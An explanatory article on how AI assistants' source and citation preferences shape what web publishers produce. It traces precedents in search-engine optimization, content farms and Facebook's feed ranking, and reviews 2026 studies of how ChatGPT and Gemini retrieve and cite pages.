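# How AI assistants' choice of sources changes what people publish

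## How can an AI assistant change the web it reads?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search product that answers questions in prose, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. All three can look up web pages while preparing an answer, and they usually link to a few of the pages they used. A publisher is anyone who puts pages online and cares whether people find them, from a newspaper or a shop to a single blogger. An assistant's choice of sources can change the web because a publisher who learns what kind of page the assistant tends to cite has a reason to produce more pages of that kind, and the assistant will later draw on them.

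Publishers adapted to search engines long before they adapted to assistants. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages, or the links to them, so that the pages rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing pages so that AI assistants are more likely to use, cite or recommend them. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term GEO in a 2023 paper.

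### From a question to a citation

Suppose someone asks an assistant which quiet kettle to buy for a small flat. The language model, which writes the answer, may produce a passable reply from its training alone, but the reply will lack this month's prices and the newest products. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also ask it to search.

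The search engine then usually receives different words from the ones the user typed. In an example from OpenAI, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, which is a drug. ChatGPT presumably found the name in the first results, in which case the pages it finds early influence which pages it looks for next. Saved memories can also affect the query. If a user once told ChatGPT about being vegan and living in San Francisco, and now asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones in that city.

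Google's systems do something similar, called "query fan-out". *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, Google's guide for website owners (dated 15 May 2026 by the marketing news site PPC Land), describes it as a set of related queries that the model generates and runs at the same time. A question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might produce one search for herbicides, another for removing weeds without chemicals and a third for prevention. The kettle question might turn into "quietest electric kettles", "small kettle reviews" and "kettle noise in decibels".

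The next step is retrieval, in which a search system picks candidate pages for each query from an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a program called a crawler has visited and copied. A page outside the index can't be picked. For its AI features, Google also requires that the page be eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet (the short extract under a link), and that the site's settings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, include the page in those features. The search system then ranks the eligible pages. Google relies on its core Search ranking for this. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information, and that placement isn't guaranteed.

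The system puts some of the retrieved material into the context, the text it gives the language model to work from. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets the model use the retrieved text as well as what it learned in training. Finally, the assistant links to some of the pages. A reader who asked about kettles might see four links under an answer for which the system had retrieved thirty pages.

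A page can therefore drop out at several points. The rewritten queries may miss it, it may rank too low to enter the context, or the model may use it but cite another page that contains the same fact. At each point the system may have a source preference, meaning a tendency, intended or not, to retrieve, use or cite pages with certain features. Outsiders see little besides the final answer and its citations, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete or incorrect.

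### The loop

An AI assistant can change the web it reads through the pages it selects. Publishers observe what it selected and change their pages or add new ones. The assistant then reads and selects from the changed web, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose Ines runs a small site that reviews kettles. She keeps each kettle for several months and writes a long, chatty account of life with it, with the verdict near the end. When people ask an assistant for a quiet kettle, it retrieves her review along with many others, but it cites four rival pages that all open with a one-sentence recommendation followed by a table of noise levels in decibels.

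Ines notices that fewer people are visiting. She asks the assistant a dozen kettle questions and writes down which sites it links to. She can also open the Generative AI performance report in Search Console, which Google says shows site owners how their own content is doing in its AI features. For her rivals' pages, she has only the assistant's answers. She notices the opening recommendation and the table, and concludes that the assistant favours these features. She could be wrong, because the four sites may also be older than hers or have more links pointing to them, and a dozen answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. People with saved memories may also be getting different links. But she has to act on something, and a page's layout is much easier to copy than its age.

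So she moves the verdict to the top, adds a noise table and cuts most of the story about her kitchen. She considers adding a separate page for every search she can imagine, such as quiet kettles for flats or for light sleepers. That would be risky, because Google's spam policy prohibits making pages for every variation of a query, including the fan-out queries, when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. She settles for two new pages.

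A few weeks later somebody else asks the kettle question. The assistant has the same model and ranking rule as before, but the pages it retrieves now include slightly more verdict-first reviews with tables and slightly fewer long personal accounts. The difference is larger if a dozen other reviewers have drawn the same conclusion as Ines. Nearly every candidate page then has a table, so tables no longer help the assistant choose between pages. Some other feature determines which page gets the link, and Ines and her rivals can start looking for it.

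### Pressure that passes through people

An assistant can lead publishers to add tables without having any aim for the web. If a machine at a packing plant rejects bent cucumbers, the plant's growers will soon sow straighter varieties. Optimization pressure is the push that a selection rule exerts on those who gain from being selected. With AI assistants, the rule for choosing sources creates the incentive, and publishers respond to it out of self-interest. Ines faces the same incentive whether engineers at the company decided that tables were useful or the model learned to favor them in training without anyone noticing.

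This mechanism can fail if any of three conditions is not met. First, the assistant must select pages in a regular way, because a random choice among the relevant pages would give publishers no pattern to copy. Second, being selected must bring the publisher some benefit, such as visitors, sales or reputation. Third, publishers must be able to acquire the favoured feature without too much effort or expense. Ines can add a table in an afternoon, but she cannot give her site a twenty-year history.

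An AI assistant can change what is on the web even if publishers never study what it cites. Suppose an assistant favors kettle reviews with tables. Sites that already had tables would get more readers and income, and their owners would keep publishing, while some of the others would give up. After a few years, a larger share of the remaining reviews would have tables, even though nobody had edited a page to suit the assistant. Publishers who watch what gets cited and imitate it speed up this process.

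Whether the result is good or bad for readers depends on how closely the favoured feature is related to quality. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. If a school's funding depends on exam scores, for example, its teachers drill pupils for the exam, and the scores become a worse measure of what the pupils know. In kettle reviews, a table of decibels was once a fair sign that the reviewer had used a sound meter. Once including a table makes a review more likely to be cited, a reviewer without a meter can copy the manufacturers' figures into one, and anyone who takes the table as a sign of careful testing, including the assistant, will be wrong more often.

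Google disputes part of this picture. In its guide for site owners, it says they need not write in a special way for AI search, break their text into small chunks or create machine-readable files for language models, and that many of the "hacks" in circulation do not work. The advice covers only Google Search, and Google has an interest in discouraging manipulation. Even if the advice is right, publishers can still gain by adapting to what Google's AI systems select. In the same guide, Google recommends first-hand reviews and an unusual point of view over summaries of common knowledge, because its AI systems look at a variety of sources and a distinctive page can stand out. If this works as Google intends, Ines should have kept her kitchen stories, and the pressure on publishers leads to better pages. Publishers also act on mistaken beliefs about what gets selected. Someone who wrongly thinks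 that assistants prefer chopped-up text will still chop up their text, and the web will contain more of it.

### How many people use assistants

The pressure on publishers grows with the number of readers who reach them, or fail to reach them, through an assistant. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion across its products. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI Mode, the assistant built into Google's search engine, also had more than one billion monthly users.

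These totals overlap because many people use more than one product, and one total counts weekly users while the others count monthly users. They also include many uses that don't involve the web, such as drafting a letter or fixing code. Figures for web search itself are scarcer. When ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that use of its search function had nearly tripled in a year. Pichai said that the AI features in Google Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. That is a lot of traffic for publishers to compete for, although we can't tell from that figure alone whether sites receive more visitors than they would have without the AI features. A kettle manufacturer also gains when an assistant recommends its kettle, even if the buyer never opens a link.

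Use of AI assistants is also concentrated. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error, so the exact shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, two companies' systems handle about four in five of those prompts, and a quirk in how either system picks its sources affects many publishers at once.

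### Live search and training data

Ines's edited review can reach an assistant by two routes, which differ mainly in speed. One is live search, which the assistant used for the kettle question. The other is training data, the huge body of text that developers use to build a language model.

The companies run separate crawlers for search and training. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results and GPTBot to collect text that may go into training. At Anthropic, ClaudeBot gathers training material, Claude-SearchBot helps to improve search results, and Claude-User fetches pages when a user's question calls for them. Site owners can admit or refuse each crawler by name in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Ines could admit the search crawlers and refuse the training ones, and so take part in the fast route but not the slow one. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic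 has also honoured a more general signal by which a site can refuse all AI training. If a site admits both of OpenAI's crawlers, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes.

An assistant that uses live search usually picks up an edit to a page within days. The edit takes effect once a crawler has revisited the page and the search index holds the new version, which happens sooner for a busy news site than for an obscure blog. If the assistant fetches the page directly while answering, the edit can affect the answer immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic give no timetable for picking up edits in their guidance on crawlers. OpenAI does say that its search systems may need about 24 hours to register a change in robots.txt, but that figure doesn't apply to edits to a page's content.

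Changes to the web take months or years to reach an assistant through training data. A developer collects text, trains a model on it, then tests and releases the model. What the model learned stays fixed until the developer trains it further or replaces it. Publishers also get hardly any feedback from training. Ines can see whether an assistant links to her page this week, but she has no practical way to find out what her page contributed to a model trained on a large part of the web. Publishers who deliberately adapt to assistants are therefore likely to focus on live search first. The effects of training can last longer, however, because a model trained on thousands of reviews that mention the same kettle brand may recommend it without searching.

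Changes that publishers make to win citations from AI assistants can also affect later models through training. If a publisher rewrites a review to win citations and the site allows training crawlers, the next crawler to visit will find the rewritten version, and a later model may learn from it.

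## What did search engines and social feeds do to writing before?

Publishers have been changing their pages to suit ranking systems since the mid-1990s, when the first search engines began to catalogue the web. Spammers, freelance writers, newspapers, product reviewers and political parties have all done it, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Keywords and links

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them and by meta tags, descriptions that a page's owner writes into its code. An owner who wanted to rank for "cheap flights" could repeat the phrase forty times, a practice called keyword stuffing. Some owners hid the repetitions from readers by making the text the same colour as the background. By 1997, search companies were adjusting their rankings to counter such tricks.

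Google, founded in 1998, added evidence that was harder to fake. Its PageRank formula scored a page by the links pointing to it. A page's PageRank is roughly the chance of finding somebody there if they surf the web by following links at random. A link from a popular page counts for more than one from an obscure page, because the surfer is more often there to follow it. As long as people linked to pages because they found them useful, links were a good guide to quality. But site owners soon began to exchange, buy and sell links, and some built thousands of sites just to create links.

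Google responded with penalties and new rules. In February 2006 it removed the German sites of BMW and Ricoh from its results for deceptive practices, and restored them after both companies apologized and fixed their pages. It began a campaign against paid links in 2007 and released Penguin, an update against link spam, in 2012.

Site owners also adapted to the countermeasures. They could label a link "nofollow" so that Google would not count it, and some put the label on minor links within their own sites to send more PageRank to the pages they wanted to promote. In 2009 Google changed how it treated the label, so the trick wasted PageRank instead of redirecting it. SEO specialists then disguised the minor links with JavaScript, which restored the old effect.

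Much of the evidence on link schemes comes from these penalties and from researchers who traced the networks. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of sites aimed at AI assistants, lists earlier studies of link-spam networks and of private blog networks, in which one operator runs many blogs to link to a site it wants to promote. There is rarely any doubt that such networks were built to promote sites rather than to serve readers. It is harder to tell whether rankings also changed the work of people who were writing for readers.

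### Content farms and Google's Panda update

A content farm produces many cheap articles on whatever people type into search engines. The best-documented one is Demand Media, a Californian company that owned the how-to site eHow. According to Poynter (2009), the company chose topics by expected revenue. Its software picked out phrases people were searching for and estimated what advertisers would pay to appear beside an article on each.

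Demand Media paid more than 7,000 writers $10 to $20 per piece to produce 5,000 articles and videos a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. Its site eHow had several articles on how to spot a fake Rolex because people phrase the same question in different ways. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), one of the freelancers said a "mysterious digital algorithm" supplied a constant flow of story ideas, and compared the job to working at McDonald's.

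On 24 February 2011, Google announced a change to its search ranking, later nicknamed Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reports that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. It was meant to lower sites that copied others or added little, and raise sites with original research, reporting and analysis. Google checked the change against the sites that people had blocked with a new browser extension. Panda dealt with 84% of the few dozen most-blocked sites, although Google had not used the blocking data to build it. The check was useful but limited, because people who install such an extension may not be typical searchers.

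The first version of Panda missed eHow. The site's visibility score from the search analytics firm Sistrix rose from 270 to 310, while rival content farms such as Mahalo lost ground, Fortune (2011) reported. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all its English-language users, began to use some of the data on blocked sites and covered more of the long tail of low-quality sites. This time eHow lost traffic, and visitors to all of Demand Media's sites fell from 75.5 million in January to just under 57 million in July. eHow got about 54% of its page views from Google searches, according to Demand Media's annual report for 2011 (*Form 10-K*).

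The company required its writers to have expertise in their subjects, removed thousands of redundant articles, halved its spending on cheap how-to pieces and put more money into video. It told investors that it had reviewed its library "in response to" the changes in search algorithms, and that removing articles had led to a $5.9 million accounting charge. This is unusually direct evidence, because the publisher itself gave the ranking change as its reason, in a document where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. By January 2012 the company's total audience had climbed back to 61.3 million, but we can't tell from visitor figures whether the new articles were better than the old ones.

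Other publishers closed instead of adapting, and their articles disappeared from the web without being rewritten. Two years after Panda, Search Engine Land checked on the sites Panda had hit and found that some companies had closed, some had laid off staff, and some had changed their names or business models.

### Headlines and story choice in newsrooms

Many journalists feared that search would replace newspapers' older idea of what deserved coverage with stories about pets and Lady Gaga. For *Search Engine Optimisation in UK news production*, Dick (2011) briefly observed work at a national online news publisher and interviewed SEO professionals at three other British media organisations. Some organisations had sophisticated SEO methods, while others lacked the time, money or management support to do much. SEO policy informed editorial policy in some cases, but there was resistance to letting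 it drive decisions. The study covered only four organisations, so it can't show how common this influence was.

A researcher writing for Nieman Lab (2010) was more reassuring. The researcher had watched the newsroom of *The Christian Science Monitor* grow more sophisticated about tracking its audience as the paper moved from a daily print edition to a website with a weekly one. Many of the newsrooms the researcher spoke to saw traffic figures as a way to get their journalism read, and had not abandoned their principles. Search seems to have influenced journalists more in Turkey, where most national newspapers set up SEO units, and Google Trends, which shows what people are searching for, directly affected which topics journalists covered. Turkish journalists considered search-driven articles necessary to compete online, despite their drawbacks.

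The effect on headlines is easier to see. A pun can work on a printed page, where a photograph and the opening paragraph explain it, but people may not understand it in a list of search results. Vanita Prasad of the New Zealand site Newsroom told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that an SEO headline has to be clear about what is happening, who is involved and where. Publishers can still use the pun for their site's own readers and write a second headline for search engines. *Web visibility and journalism*, by Lopezosa, Alcaraz-Martínez and colleagues, lists these dual headlines among the common practices in news media.

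How editors choose stories is harder to study than how they write headlines. An editor who assigns an article because a phrase is trending may leave another unwritten, and no archive will contain it. Interviews can show that editors look at search data, but they are a poor way to count the articles readers missed.

### Affiliate product reviews

Many review sites depend on affiliate links for income. If a reader follows a link from a kettle review to a shop and buys the kettle, the reviewer gets a commission. The commission is the same whether the reviewer used the kettle for a year or never touched it, so a higher search rank can earn more than better testing.

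Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed such reviews for a year. They put the word "best" in front of product categories from two public lists, which gave them 7,392 queries after cleaning, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". For each query, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this on 24 August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until 19 September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time.

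For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by a simple word-matching formula. Hardly any publisher would have optimized for it. ChatNoir searched ClueWeb22, a stored collection of 200 million popular pages. The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand into categories such as magazines, shops and spam.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
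|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | not counted |

The last row makes the search engines look worse than they were, because most web pages are not product reviews and have nothing to sell. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, but still an imperfect one, because only 39% of its results were reviews by the researchers' test, against 54% of Startpage's. According to the paper's abstract, a majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but these counts don't support a claim that strong.

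Within the top 20, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, longer texts and more repetitive wording on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links on pages at that rank was −0.99 (negative because the best rank has the lowest number). But individual pages varied so much that the number of affiliate links could not predict where any one of them would rank.

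The answer to the question in the title was mixed. Spam sites often vanished after a Google update, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next one. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started from a worse position but improved more. The number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, vocabulary became less varied in the results of every search engine, which the researchers took as a sign that text quality was not improving. They measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, regardless of its quality, so longer pages could explain part of the decline.

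Google objected that the study looked narrowly at product reviews, Fortune (2024) reported. A bigger problem with using the study as evidence about writing is that it recorded which pages the search engines showed, and those can change without any publisher editing a word. A few observations do suggest that publishers changed what they published. Some spam sites had begun as apparently legitimate review sites and later switched to product lists scraped from Amazon. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared frequently in results, and the researchers suspected that low-quality review sections had become a lucrative sideline for them.

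Later evidence is patchier. HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers, complained that Google's updates kept taking traffic from honest independent reviewers while sparing big brands. Search Engine Journal reported that Google took the complaint seriously. Google also said that it doesn't normally check the claims on web pages by hand, and that phrases meant to imply a hands-on test are not a ranking signal. If that is right, adding "we tested" to an untested review doesn't in itself raise its rank, although some readers may believe the claim.

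*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) studied different queries, so it can't settle the dispute over reviews. Three core updates and two spam updates during the study appeared to have no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google showed. But only about 36% of the pages returned for a query in October 2023 were still returned for it the following March.

### Facebook's 2018 change to its feed

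In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the personalized scroll of posts and links that users see, would favour "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal company documents, describes the points system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, an argument with ten significant comments earned as many points as 300 likes.

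That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral and that publishers had an incentive to make more of it. One example was BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts on self-care and animals did not spread as easily. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

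Facebook's researchers heard similar things from political parties. In an internal report of April 2019, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

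Facebook's own staff collected these first-hand accounts of people changing what they wrote because a ranking had changed, and did so for internal use, but the accounts are still self-reports. The 80% figure is the Polish team's estimate of its own output, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its nastiness. Peretti had a grievance too, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but that count covers the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which could explain much of the rise.

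Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, citing research that found some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

That team found that part of the problem came from a boost Facebook gave to posts it expected people to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the 2018 change was designed to raise. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely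 people were to comment on or share political posts.

### Useful adaptation

Optimization also includes a lot of routine, harmless work. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate by Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form. The estimate counts signs such as SEO plugins and how fast a page loads, and making a page load faster doesn't harm anyone.

One way to tell useful adaptations from harmful ones is to ask whether readers would still benefit if ranking systems didn't detect the change. Clear headings pass this test because people can skim them. So do labels that state who wrote an article and when, and written descriptions of images, which blind readers can hear through a screen reader. Demand Media's new rule that its writers should know their subject also passes. Hidden text and a fourth article about fake Rolexes fail.

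Some changes can help or hurt readers. A plain headline helps them find an article, but a headline can also promise more than the article contains. Heavy optimization may also put readers off. In a user study of medical websites by Sebastian Schultheiß and colleagues, the more optimized a page was, the less expert it seemed to readers. This correlation can't show that optimization made the pages worse, since the owners of weaker sites may try harder to rank.

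### How much of this did ranking cause?

Most of this evidence is observational, and other things were changing at the same time as rankings. Demand Media's software chose topics by what advertisers would pay as well as by what people searched for. About a third of the company's revenue in 2011 came from its advertising and content arrangements with Google, whose search engine was demoting eHow that same year. Without online advertising, a high rank for an article about fake Rolexes would have been worth very little.

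Cheap publishing mattered too. Demand Media told investors that a weak job market and newspaper layoffs had helped it recruit freelancers. *In Demand* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010), an account of a week inside the company, was written by a journalist who had lost a job at *The Miami Herald* in 2009 after eight years there. Readers were changing as well. Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook had declined through 2017, before the new ranking, and a Facebook data scientist later wrote that the company's teams "never really figured out why".

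The evidence is strongest where a ranking changed abruptly and publishers said they changed course because of it, as Demand Media and the Polish party did. Even these cases lack a comparison group. Panda might have provided one, because Google launched it in the United States in February 2011, extended it to English-language searches worldwide in April and brought it to most other languages in August. Someone with archived pages could compare how American and German how-to sites changed between February and August. But German publishers had read the news from America, and some may have started deleting articles early. Controlled ranking competitions avoid this problem, because the researchers set the ranking rule and can compare what people write under different rules.

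## Which sources do AI assistants prefer?

Most early studies of which pages AI assistants retrieve, use and cite recorded only the finished answers, so they couldn't show at which step a page was left out. Two studies from autumn 2026 also recorded the earlier steps.

### Following pages from search to citation

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They did the same with 55 questions about a niche kind of business software. In total, they collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. They also downloaded the cited pages and measured fourteen features of each, including its length, its age, whether it had a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), and how closely its title and paragraphs matched the questions.

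Popular websites get more citations for many reasons, so the researchers compared each page only with other pages on the same website. In the home internet collection, the fourteen features together explained just 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited a page. Chance wasn't the main reason this figure was so low, because some pages were consistently cited more than others on the same website. Across the three assistants, a page's citations on odd days closely matched its citations on even days (a correlation of 0.82).

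The researchers then replayed the questions 13 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use to reach its models. The API returns the model's search queries and a ranked list of the pages they found. On average, ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question and cited three of them. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. How often a page appeared on the list and how often it was in the top five together explained 32% of the variation in its citations.

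Comparing 32% with 2.8% makes content look less important than it is. ChatGPT can't cite a page it hasn't retrieved, so a measure of retrieval was bound to do well, and it doesn't explain why the search system picked the page. The 2.8% also covers only pages with at least two citations. When the researchers compared cited pages on the internet providers' websites with pages there that no assistant had cited, a page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better had about twelve times the odds of getting any citation. Relevance seems to strongly affect whether a page is cited at all, but to have little effect on how often.

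In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the data that the ChatGPT website sent to their browser between March and July 2026, which listed search queries, retrieved pages and citations. They took 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, from a public collection of people's conversations with AI search systems. They asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant each question 20 times. They also collected smaller samples, of about 30 questions each, from two versions that OpenAI retired during the study.

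| ChatGPT version | Search queries per answer | Main candidate pages | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39 | 5.9 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 19 | 5.6 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 74 | 7.8 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23 | 6.5 |

The number of candidates varied about fourfold between versions, but the number of citations hardly changed. The citation counts may exceed the number of pages users saw, because they include supporting pages that ChatGPT attached to a source but did not necessarily show.

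The candidates also changed from one run to the next. With 5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Pages that appeared often were also more likely to be cited when they did appear. When a cited and an uncited candidate for the same question were compared, the cited one had appeared more often in the other runs about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

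Position in the list was a slightly weaker guide, at 62%, and candidates beyond position 15 still had a 19% chance of a citation. Chen and Koudas found a much steeper decline. The generous counting may explain part of the difference, and the API may behave differently from the website. Jiang and colleagues put their questions to both, and the API's citations included only 13% of the pages that 5.5 Instant cited on the website. API studies therefore don't reliably show which exact pages ChatGPT's users see, although the broader patterns may also hold on the website.

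### Why the search system finds some pages and misses others

Whether an assistant finds a page depends first on the words it searches for. In the replays by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT wrote about four short queries per question and kept 43% of the user's words. It wrote new queries each time, so two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries. Jiang and colleagues found that, on the ChatGPT website, 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant searched only in English in more than two-thirds of the runs that began with a Chinese question. English-only queries can put a Chinese-language page at a disadvantage before the search system compares it with other pages.

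What a model learned in training also affects its live searches. Chen and Koudas asked the models, with search switched off, which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. ChatGPT included the brands it had recommended in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. The websites it had recommended received 47% of its citations, compared with 25% for websites it had recommended for a different question. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, similarly reports that in 21 of 27 ChatGPT conversations examined by the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan, the first search included a brand the user had not typed.

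A high rank on Google was a poor predictor of whether AI assistants would retrieve a page. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries on Google, and 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from the top 50 results. About half came from websites that did appear there, so ChatGPT was often choosing different pages from the same sites. Of the pages Gemini cited, 93% were also missing from Google's top 50. The researchers tested Gemini through its API, so this result may not contradict Google's statement that the AI features in its search engine rely on its core Search ranking.

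Links from other websites may still affect which pages Gemini cites. Among pages on the same website, those with one standard deviation more sites linking to them had 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. The researchers counted the links after the citations, so some sites may have linked to a page because they found it through an assistant.

Disallowing a crawler doesn't always keep a page out of an AI assistant's citations. Of the pages ChatGPT cited, 7.1% were on sites whose robots.txt file disallowed OpenAI's search crawler when the researchers checked. Some owners may have added the rule after the crawler had visited.

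### From the context to the answer

Once a page is in a model's context, its position among the sources can affect whether the model cites it. Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of position. Part of the advantage of ranking first on ChatGPT's list therefore comes from being read first.

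Jiang and colleagues noticed that pages cited on the ChatGPT website tended to have longer snippets, the extracts that the search system passes to the model. For 5.5 Instant, about 17% of cited snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of uncited ones. A longer snippet may give the model enough evidence that it doesn't need to look further, or it may just mean that the search system already rated the page highly.

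Assistants can also recommend something without citing a page that mentions it. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named an internet provider that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages named that provider. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas wrote product descriptions, attached brand names to them at random and told the model that the names were random. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Both experiments used small, cheap models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

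### Company websites, forums and newspapers

Marketers distinguish between a company's own pages and "earned" coverage, such as independent reviews and news reports. In 2025, AI assistants seemed to clearly prefer earned coverage. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) compared Google with a version of ChatGPT on questions such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". For consumer electronics in the United States, 92.1% of ChatGPT's sources were earned, compared with roughly half of Google's. For cars, the shares were 81.9% for ChatGPT and 45.1% for Google.

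A year later, Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly cited the internet providers' own websites. The table shows this result alongside the 2025 results for questions about well-known brands.

| Assistant | Citations to company sites, 2025 | Citations to forums and social media, 2025 | Citations to company sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.5% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Gemini | 25.1% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
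| Perplexity | 8.8% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude | 6.8% | 5.9% | not tested |

ChatGPT's tenfold rise may be due to different questions rather than a change in its preferences. The 2025 questions were requests for brand rankings, which reviewers write, while many of the 2026 questions were about prices, equipment and customer support, where the provider is often the best source. Chen and Chen themselves found that ChatGPT used more company pages when people wanted to buy something. But the models were different too, and nobody has put the same questions to both.

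Independent coverage mattered most for companies the models had little information about. Chen and Koudas found that the odds of ChatGPT naming a business software vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited an independent page that named the vendor. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times as high.

ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads without citing them. A thread's odds of being cited were less than a third of those of other pages at the same rank. Reddit received 2.2% of ChatGPT's citations and 13.1% of Gemini's. Assistants that write long reports also draw on user-written material. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three open research systems and found that 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. Google's Gemini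 Deep Research gave such sites 12.1% of its citations. One open system retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group about comparing products. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of political questions in which about 30% of citations went to user-written material.

The evidence on news outlets is more limited. Jiang and colleagues sorted candidate pages into ordinary search results, news and academic work. News pages were the most likely to receive at least one citation from ChatGPT 5.3 Instant (52.0%), but academic pages were the most likely with 5.5 Instant (49.2%). Being a news outlet may not be enough to get cited, because a 2025 study by Kai-Cheng Yang found that AI search systems concentrate their news citations on a few outlets.

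### Relevance and credibility

People judge a web page partly by signs of credibility, such as references and a neutral tone. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether language models do the same. They collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A passage won if the model's answer agreed with it. They then edited the passages and counted the wins again.

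Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made no difference or lowered a passage's chances. Starting the passage by stating that it was about the question helped much more. The models included GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The passages came without a web address or publisher's name, so the experiment tested the effect of credible writing but not of a credible publisher.

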